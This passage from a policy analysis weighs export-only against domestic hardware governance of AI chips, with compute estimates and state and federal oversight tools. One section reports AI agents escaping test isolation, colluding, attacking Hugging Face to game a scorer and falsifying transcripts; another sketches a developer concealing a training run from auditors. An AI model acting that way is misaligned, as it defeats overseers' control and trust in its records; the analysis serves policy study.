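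The remaining disagreement is about whether companies or the government should decide on location verification. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece from March 2026, accepts that companies have good commercial reasons to verify locations but opposes a government mandate, which it says would make American technology look government-controlled. On paper, Nvidia's new policy is a company decision rather than a mandate. That may make little difference to a Malaysian provider, because the tool will supply evidence to US government auditors and refusing it would put the provider's chip supply at risk.

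On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he blamed the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China on a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Weeks earlier, he had said that Nvidia had counted every one of Megaspeed's GPUs. If the supply chain is that hard to follow, a tracking signal from the chip becomes more useful. Huang presented Fleet Intelligence to the senators as a way to curb smuggling, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

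### Who gains from rules that bind only others

Frontier developers in the United States could benefit from export rules even if they never asked for them. The clearest example is the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal that would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* explains that a chipmaker would have had to offer the chips to American companies before selling them to China or certain other countries. The chipmaker would also have had to show that foreign buyers were not getting a better price.

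Neuffer (2025) told congressional leaders that the bill would be impossible to comply with. Under his reading, a chipmaker would have to certify that no one in the United States wanted the chips, and anyone could hold up an export indefinitely by expressing interest. He added that the bill would extend controls to more than 140 new countries and to chips for gaming consoles. If he was right, a developer in Texas could have blocked some of Nvidia's sales without taking on any duty of its own.

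The developer would have gained from priority only if chips were scarce. Suppose Nvidia can make 1 million chips in a year, American buyers want 900,000 and buyers in the listed countries want 200,000. If Nvidia divides its output in proportion to demand, American buyers get about 818,000. With priority, they get all 900,000. If Nvidia can make 1.1 million, it can fill every order, so priority makes no difference.

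People disagreed about whether Nvidia's sales to China reduced the supply for other customers. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Transformer that every chip Nvidia sold to China would leave one fewer for customers elsewhere. Nvidia replied that sales of its less advanced H20 had no effect on the supply of its other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund doubted this, because the H20 and more advanced chips use the same components and come from the same factories.

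The bill might benefit the major frontier developers, but none had published a formal position on it when Transformer covered it in autumn 2025. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, suggested that they feared Nvidia would move them to the back of the queue. A developer that depends on Nvidia may therefore keep quiet about a rule it would like, so its silence is weak evidence of its preferences.

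Anthropic could speak more freely because it also uses chips from Amazon and Google. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the Trump administration to preserve and strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule. The company wanted to limit China's access to computing power and to have American firms build AI infrastructure in America. It estimated that countries limited to the older chips the rule allowed could face training costs ten times higher by 2027.

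Those arguments match Anthropic's commercial interests. Under the Diffusion Rule, it would face weaker Chinese rivals while its American clusters stayed free of the limits on chips. But the rule also controlled the export of some model weights, which could have restricted frontier developers' own products abroad. Self-interest does not fully explain Anthropic's defense of the rule, and its stated fear that rivals would use powerful AI as a weapon may well be sincere.

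Nvidia's lobbying helped remove the GAIN AI Act, a chip bill, from the 2025 defence package. Yet that December, Huang told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). A year later, after Huang again said that the best chips should go to US companies, the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, confronted him. According to Eastland, Banks claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill, and Huang replied that he did not know its details. The exchange suggests that Nvidia accepts American priority in principle but not as a legal condition on its exports.

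### Was the domestic exemption a concession?

The timing suggests that the exemption for domestic chips was not simply a concession to cloud companies and frontier developers, though it would suit them. When sponsors introduced the House bill in May 2025, Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described a requirement for companies to verify the location of chips "before exporting them". Cotton's Senate bill had the same limit. The trade associations wrote their letter two months later, objecting to a bill that already excluded American clusters.

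The Semiconductor Industry Association still opposed the bill in March 2026, the month the House committee approved it unanimously. The changes to the bill that most resemble concessions to the industry are the site audits, owners' statements and longer deadlines, which address complaints about untested technology and rushed rules.

The explicit clause on domestic chips is harder to explain. The House text of June 2026 includes it, but Cotton's original does not. A cloud company may have asked for reassurance, or a drafter may have wanted to prevent a misreading. Because the clause changes little in practice, a sponsor would have lost little by agreeing to it.

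The December hearing offers another explanation for the bill's scope. In her opening statement, Senator Warren said she would fight in the next Congress to rein in AI development. She then set that dispute aside and argued that Americans of every view on AI regulation want to keep the technology from China's military (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An export-only bill can win votes from senators who would never agree on rules for American developers, so the sponsors could have chosen that scope without any bargain with industry.

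The public evidence does not rule out a private understanding before May 2025. Nvidia had enough influence to help remove the GAIN AI Act that year, and sponsors could have anticipated opposition from cloud companies without being asked. Committee drafts or correspondence might show who requested the domestic clause. Lobbying disclosures are less likely to, since they usually list the bill and the amount spent but not the wording a company wanted.

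## How much safety value depends on scope

People on both sides of the scope debate say chip mechanisms would make AI safer, but they have different dangers in mind. A foreign state or group might misuse AI, or a thief might steal a model's weights. A developer might lose control of its own system, or release one hastily because a rival is close behind. These dangers arise in different places, so the value of a mechanism depends on which chips carry it and what it checks.

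### Place and function

A rule's scope of place is the set of chips it covers. Its scope of function is what the mechanism on those chips checks or limits. Lawmakers could widen either one without widening the other.

| | Exported chips only | Chips in the United States too |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is | The Chip Security Act | A chip registry that included domestic sales |
| What the chip computes | The workload verification that Cotton's bill told Commerce to study | FlexHEG on a frontier developer's cluster |

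If Congress extended the Chip Security Act to American clusters and changed nothing else, the Texan developer's 100,000 chips would respond to a nearby server every day, and the response times would show that they were in or near Texas. The responses would be the same whether the chips were idle, serving customers or finishing a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the extension would neither limit nor check such a run.

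A regulator could still learn something about training from location data, because the number of chips at a site limits how much computation it can do. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, while 1,000 chips would need about eight years. A map of American chips would show which sites could train a frontier model. But the leading developers and several of their largest sites are publicly known, so the map would mainly help if a developer hid a cluster.

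Existing rules on training have the same gap. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari finds that the EU, like the United States and Britain, has no independent technical means of checking the figures developers report. Software has identified AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But those results come from cooperative cloud environments, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises a training run.

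### Where the frontier chips are

Most new AI computing power goes to the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 went there and about 10% went to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures. It rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China received 18% of the chips by number, but many were slower models.

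Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The owners don't always train the models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The next table combines that information with estimates of use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measured in H100-equivalents.

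| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company, with some rented |
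| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

All five developers are American. Together they used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running worldwide, or 38%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says only that their share was probably under half, because nobody knows how long chips wait between sale and installation. Much of the rest runs systems that recommend posts and advertisements, or serves smaller developers.

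Estimates for China are rougher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 by two separate methods, counting chips and working back from the compute Chinese models require. A more recent Institute for Progress estimate, reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, is 4.6 million. Even the higher figure is less than three times what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

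Chinese models are closer to the frontier than these numbers suggest. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times the computing power. ServerNews describes that ratio as a comparison of computing power for training, which may explain why it is larger than the totals above imply.

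### How much frontier training each scope would cover

No public dataset records where each developer trains its models, so any estimate of coverage needs assumptions. These are reasonable starting points:

1. The five developers in the table do all frontier training, and they use 6.1 million H100-equivalents.
2. Half of that goes to research and training and the rest to serving customers, which is roughly how OpenAI divided its computing in 2025.
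3. 85% of the research and training happens in the United States.
4. Every chip counts as new, so neither rule misses chips already in use.

Research and training then use about 3.06 million H100-equivalents, 2.6 million in the United States and 460,000 abroad. An export-only rule would cover 15% of them, while a rule that also applied in the United States would cover all of them.

The third assumption is the weakest. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's main campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and SpaceXAI's two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee had about 550,000. But those sites account for only a sixth of the five developers' computing, and American cloud companies often build abroad. Export-only scope would cover 28% of the developers' chips if they were spread like the world's AI chips in general, with 72% in the United States, and 5% if 95% were at home, so it would miss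 most frontier training in every case.

The export share could grow. The Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, reports that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers, while power shortages, permitting rules and local opposition make it harder to build in the United States. If a developer moved a cluster from Texas to the Gulf, the Chip Security Act would cover it, but the government would learn only that the chips were still in the Gulf and would get no information about the training done on them.

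The 100% figure also overstates domestic coverage. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that applied only to runs above 10²⁶ operations would not cover most of those experiments. The estimate also leaves out Chinese developers.

### Misuse by foreign states and groups

Export-only scope is most useful against a hostile state that needs large amounts of computing power. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a guest commentary on an AI policy website, argues that the United States loses control over how people use a chip once it is sold abroad. The buyer could train a dangerous model of the kind that leading developers restrict until they have built safeguards. By the commentary's count, Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware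 in 2024. A location check can't stop a state from misusing the chips it already has, but it can make it harder to smuggle in more.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that controlling hardware will achieve much. The London think tank points out that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and that export controls did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing a highly competitive model cheaply. This is a good argument for Chatham House's conclusion that relying on chips alone is a mistake. It is a weaker argument that chips no longer matter, because better algorithms also help the country with more chips.

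Location checks cannot detect remote chip rental, which is growing. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That would raise the rented share of China's computing from about 22% to 32%. ChinaTalk estimates the share at two-fifths, well above the institute's figure for this year.

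A small group is harder to stop than a state, because it can use a model that someone else has trained. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best of these open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is as good at cyber-attacks as the leading closed models were six to seven months earlier. A group that downloads such a model could run it on a handful of chips, bought or rented in almost any country. Hardware-enabled governance would barely affect that group, whether it covered only exported chips or domestic developers too.

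Domestic scope would help somewhat against a foreign customer who rents a large cluster in the United States. A workload check could show that the customer was training a very large model rather than just running one. But AI Frontiers argues that American cloud providers can already vet their customers and watch for prohibited training, so the chip would mostly provide a second source of evidence.

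### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and, with enough hardware, can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a state with millions of H100-equivalents could already run a stolen model. Reducing chip smuggling would limit how many copies the state could run at once, which matters if it wants thousands of agents searching for software flaws.

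Preventing the theft of model weights depends on securing the machines that hold them. Many of these machines are in American clusters, which export-only rules would not cover. A domestic mandate could require every frontier developer to protect its weights with hardware attestation, as some companies already do. Developers already have good reason to protect their most valuable asset, so the mandate would matter mainly for a company that was careless or in a hurry.

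Location checks would do very little against the theft of model weights, wherever the chips were. They could reveal that someone had stolen a server, but they wouldn't detect a thief copying the weights over a network, because the chips wouldn't move.

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an investor's summary, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that America's advantage in training computing would be worth a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation by Chinese developers closes roughly half of that lead. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation. Requests made for distillation look much like any other customer's, so the practice would be hard to detect from the chip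 under either scope.

### Loss of control at the developer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The company attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

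Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day as many of the agents' runs ended. The attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it.

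The investigators did not take payment from OpenAI, but the company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The counts are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the huge volume of transcripts. The central finding is better supported, because OpenAI also says that its models broke out of isolation and entered another company's systems.

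There were other cases in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot.

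In each of these cases, the danger came from a developer that lawfully owned or rented its AI chips and was working on its own models before or apart from any public sale. OpenAI rents most of its computing from American cloud companies, so the chips in the July incident were probably in the United States. Even if they had been in Malaysia, the Chip Security Act would have made no difference, because nobody had diverted them.

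Most of the mechanisms under discussion would have failed in July even if they had applied to domestic chips. A location check would have shown that the chips were where they were supposed to be. A cap of 10²⁶ operations applies to training, but the agents were being tested. A limit on linking chips would not have stopped the agents from communicating, because they exchanged messages through ordinary software.

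An operating licence would have stopped the agents only if its issuer had known that something was wrong. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it and about a week after it ended. Even if licences had lasted only seven hours, as they might under Aguirre's proposal, the issuer would have kept renewing them throughout the attack.

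Attestation comes a little closer to addressing the problem, because a chip could refuse to run an agent unless the approved isolation software was loaded. But attestation only confirms that the software is the approved version. It wouldn't detect flaws in that version, and the agents found weaknesses in systems that OpenAI had set up itself.

Hardware records could have had some value afterwards. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though on a small scale. An auditing processor outside the agents' reach might have kept a record they could not edit, and investigators could have compared it with the transcripts. But METR's own list of what investigators need, as The Decoder reports it, depends on access to the company rather than to its chips: the ability to run the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search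 the training data.

One investigator, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the July incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. If that is right, the best argument for a domestic mechanism concerns a worse incident, in which agents have compromised so much of a developer's infrastructure that the developer cannot trust its own software to shut them down. An off-switch in the chip, with keys held elsewhere, might still work. It would need to act within minutes rather than at the next renewal, and Nvidia considers this kind of remote switch a security flaw. The July incident makes it more plausible both that such a switch is needed and that a badly built one would be dangerous.

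### Haste and the argument from a preserved lead

Export-only scope might make American developers more careful even though it places no duty on them at home. The argument is that restricting chips slows Chinese developers, which preserves the American lead and gives American developers time to be cautious. The Institute for Progress supports the first part of this argument, calling restrictions on powerful chips the best way to maximise America's computing advantage in the short term.

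Location checks can help with the first step only by preventing smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. If the checks had stopped all of it and China's training compute had fallen by the same third, America's advantage in training compute would have risen from 16-fold to 24-fold. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead before distillation, and each doubling contributes equally, then each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. That increase would therefore add nearly two months to the lead, which distillation would cut to about one.

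The real gain would probably be smaller. The checks would not catch every smuggler or recover chips already in China, and the estimate of 13 months comes from a secondary source. The US government could also undo the gain by allowing legal sales. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a January 2026 rule could permit exports to China of up to one million chips as fast as Nvidia's H200. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 in raw arithmetic, so those sales could exceed the median estimate of all chips smuggled through 2025.

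The second step assumes that developers would use extra time for caution, and the events of 2026 give that assumption mixed support. American developers did slow down while they had a lead. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved outside tools. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

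But the lead had existed all year, and OpenAI paused only after its agents had escaped their controls, so the incidents explain the timing better than the lead does. Companies also kept releasing models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after naming it the first of its models to reach the highest level of cyber-attack risk in its safety framework. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's second pause becoming public. OpenAI's nearest rivals were American, so no export rule could have slowed them.

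Some officials treat a lead as a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". Chatham House says the Chip Security Act is meant to gain time to advance American AI. That is different from using the time to make it safer.

The best reply is that a lead makes caution easier, even if it does not cause it. A two-week pause uses up about 7% of a lead of six and a half months, but nearly half of a one-month lead. A longer pause would be much harder for a company or government to justify if a Chinese developer could overtake within weeks. 80,000 Hours argues that China keeps up only with American help, so the United States has more room to slow down than people assume. Distillation strengthens this argument, because Chinese developers who learn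 from American models would presumably slow down too if no new ones appeared.

A lead can also help people other than developers. 80,000 Hours expects that within months China will have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which raised serious national security concerns in early 2026. Until then, software companies have time to find and fix the flaws that such a model could exploit. They benefit from the delay whether or not any developer in the United States slows down.

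So the second step is plausible for a government or company that already wants to be careful. But a larger lead over China is not enough reason to expect American developers to become careful, because they also compete with each other.

Domestic workload checks could help with that competition. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to halt training runs above 10²⁶ operations for three months. FlexHEG certificates could show each company that the others had kept to the limit. A pause like the one OpenAI announced in September would be harder to check, because it also covered tests and other uses of a model with outside tools. A chip that can count operations may not reliably distinguish those uses from ordinary customer service.

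### Which safety claims survive export-only scope

Each entry below assumes the mechanism works as designed. Domestic workload checks are the furthest from doing so, because flexHEG has not yet been fully built.

| Risk | Location checks on exports | Location checks at home too | Workload checks or limits at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a foreign state or group | Some help against a state that smuggles chips; little against a small group | Could expose chips bought in the United States and smuggled out | Could reveal a foreign customer's large training run |
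| Theft of weights | Limits how many copies a thief can run | Could reveal a stolen server | Attestation could keep weights off altered machines |
| Loss of control at the developer | None | Almost none | Could limit training; would probably not have stopped the July agents |
| Unsafe haste | A slightly longer lead over China | Little more than checks on exports | Could let American rivals verify each other's limits |

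If the rules cover only exported chips, the strongest remaining claim is that tracking makes it harder for a hostile state to build up computing power. That claim justifies the Chip Security Act without relying on any claim about safety at American developers. The claim about preserving a lead is weaker under this scope, since the lead would amount to a delay of perhaps a month, which others may or may not use well.

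Claims that hardware-enabled governance would reduce the risk of losing control of AI do not hold if it covers only exported chips. Extending location checks to domestic chips would not change this, so a supporter of domestic scope who accepted that extension as a compromise would still lack checks on what those chips are running. The strongest justification for domestic workload checks is competition among American developers. The July incident is a weaker argument for them than it first appears, because the failure was in isolating agents on chips that OpenAI was fully entitled to use.

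## Whether ordinary law can govern developers without chip mechanisms

One argument against domestic chip mechanisms is that they would take years of engineering to produce evidence that officials could get with a subpoena. A frontier developer in Texas is easier to find than a smuggled chip, and Congress could let an agency demand the developer's records, inspect its data centre, order an outside audit and fine it for lying.

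The small number of frontier developers supports the case that ordinary law can govern them without chip mechanisms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect only five to ten American firms to be at the frontier. They would regulate these companies as whole firms, as American law already does with banks and insurers. The law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, suggests that with roughly five developers to assess, government staff could be faster and more independent than a new private audit industry.

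The reply is that an agency can have legal authority over a developer without knowing what the developer is doing. The agency has to know what to ask for before it can issue a useful subpoena, and it can impose a fine only after the event. In July 2026, OpenAI had complete access to its own records, yet it needed about a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its agents. A regulator who depended on those records could hardly have known sooner.

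### What each domestic tool can see

The 2023 executive order came closest to a federal system for monitoring training runs. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large clusters had to report their location and computing power. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting such reports every quarter and requiring them to cover plans for the next six months, so officials might have learned of a run before it began. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule.

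States have begun to regulate frontier developers without chip mechanisms. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). The California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's usual deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, and Illinois adds an outside audit. None of the three limits how much computing power developers can use in a training run.

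OpenAI has proposed a federal law modelled on these three, with an annual audit. Khan identifies a weakness in the proposed audit. The developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor tests whether the company followed it, but not whether the company's public reports are complete or its redactions justified. Khan would have developers file an unredacted version with a regulator.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers training more directly. The signatories promised controls to monitor their models "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would each check those controls. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino's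 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes. It also does not appoint a common auditor or specify one testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

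An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a separate voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked President Trump to publish the scheme's confidential terms.

Outside evaluators working inside frontier developers would be closest to the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this arrangement in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. How much the evaluators learn will depend on which systems each company lets them use.

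| Tool | Position in early December 2026 | What outsiders learn | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 federal reporting duty | Revoked | The developer's own account of its training runs and clusters | Every quarter under the BIS proposal, sometimes before a run |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The safety framework and serious incidents | Incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Incidents within 72 hours |
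| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed by the legislature in May | An outside auditor's findings as well | After each audit |
| Federal pre-release review | Voluntary, on confidential terms | How the finished model behaves | Up to 30 days before release |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December | Whether the company's own controls work | On a schedule the company sets |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | Whatever the company gives them access to | Possibly the same day |

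### A hidden training run

Suppose a 2027 federal law forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations without approval, and the government has restored the quarterly reports. The Texan developer starts a run on its 100,000 chips on 1 March. At the speed assumed earlier, the run reaches the limit on 30 March and continues until 27 May, by which time it has used 3 × 10²⁶ operations. But from 30 March, the company records the cluster as serving customers.

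The quarterly reports would not reveal the violation, because the company writes them. Its April report would show a run that ended just below the limit, and its July report would show a busy cluster with many customers. But filing false reports would add a crime to the broken rule, since knowingly lying to a federal agency can carry up to five years in prison. A run of this size also needs many engineers, and any of them could go to the authorities, though that might happen on 31 March or never.

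An audit of 2027 might finish in early 2028, nearly a year after the company crossed the limit. A good auditor could catch the lie by comparing the cluster's work with the company's sales. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token (a short piece of text) needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to process each one. The hidden part of the run used 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if serving customers were only a quarter as efficient as training, that much chip time should have produced about 250 trillion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, the company should have earned $250 million, but the auditor would find no such income.

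A more careful company would record the work as internal experiments, which bring in no money. This would be believable because experiments used most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024. The auditor would then need the technical logs, but might never request them if the audit covered only the company's own safety framework.

An embedded evaluator could find the run much sooner. The software that assigns work to chips would show one job still occupying the whole cluster on 31 March, however it was labelled in the official records. An evaluator with live access to that software might raise the alarm the same day, while one who could only test models and interview staff might notice nothing until somebody mentioned the new model. But if the company could edit the evaluator's findings, as OpenAI could with the report on the July incident, the evaluator might discover the breach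 and be unable to tell the regulator.

A chip-based count would work even if no one suspected the developer. If the cluster had working flexHEG processors with the limit in their firmware, the run would halt on 30 March. If the processors only issued certificates, the developer could not produce a valid one for that run, and the regulator would know when the certificate was due, which would be 31 March if certificates were monthly. The count could still miss work on chips outside the scheme.

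In this case, an evaluator with live access is about as quick as the chip and does not depend on hardware that nobody has finished building. But the chip's evidence does not depend on the developer's continued cooperation. A developer can move a project to a system the evaluator never sees, but it could not change the flexHEG firmware without the other signatories' consent.

How quickly a limit must be enforced depends on its purpose. A large fine a year later might be enough if the limit is meant to keep competition fair, but a year is far too long if the danger is that the finished model will escape its developer's control or that someone will steal it. The fine also has to be large. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the 58 extra days of computing would be worth about $278 million. California's law allows at most $1 million per violation, less than half a per cent of that, and the fine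 would apply only if the company had, for example, put the limit in its published framework and lied about keeping to it.

### What the count would have to include

Both an auditor and a chip need a rule for which operations count toward a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several hard questions, including whether to count the computing that generates artificial training data. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ operations generating such data and 8 × 10²⁵ training a model on it. The total of 1.3 × 10²⁶ exceeds the limit, but the training alone does not. A flexHEG processor could add up the operations under either rule, but Congress or a regulator would have to choose the rule, and developers would have a reason to arrange their work around it.

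Similar questions arise when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or when a model keeps learning after release. In each case, a chip could exactly measure something that the law had defined poorly.

Ball's objection that limits on training compute miss reasoning models also applies to limits enforced by counting operations on chips. He and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. They think it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so a hardware limit at that threshold would not have applied to it. Rules for developers could also cover practices that an operation count can't reveal, such as how they guard against sabotage by their own staff.

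Their objection is strong against using a count as the main test of danger. It is weaker if companies have agreed on a limit for other reasons, such as a joint pause, and want proof that their rivals are complying.

### How export law reached Anthropic at home

The US government has already used export law to control a domestic frontier developer without any mechanism in its chips. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

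The letter applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign-national employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

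US officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the method it had seen exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, described the same method as enabling a cyber weapon.

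On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, as Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) records. Anthropic had meanwhile committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

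The order therefore obtained commitments that no American AI safety law required. It also made voluntary cooperation harder for other developers to refuse. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out mandatory government licensing. But in July, according to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

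The order could have severely affected staff if it had lasted. The rule does not treat US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, wherever they were born. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate the effect when they argue that such a ban shuts most of the leading developers' engineers out of their own models, on the grounds that up to 70% of technical staff were born abroad. Still, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that had alarmed the government.

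### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company by letter that it needs a licence because an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. BIS can send such a letter without first seeking public comment on a rule, and Kessler testified that the Anthropic letter did not go through review by other departments.

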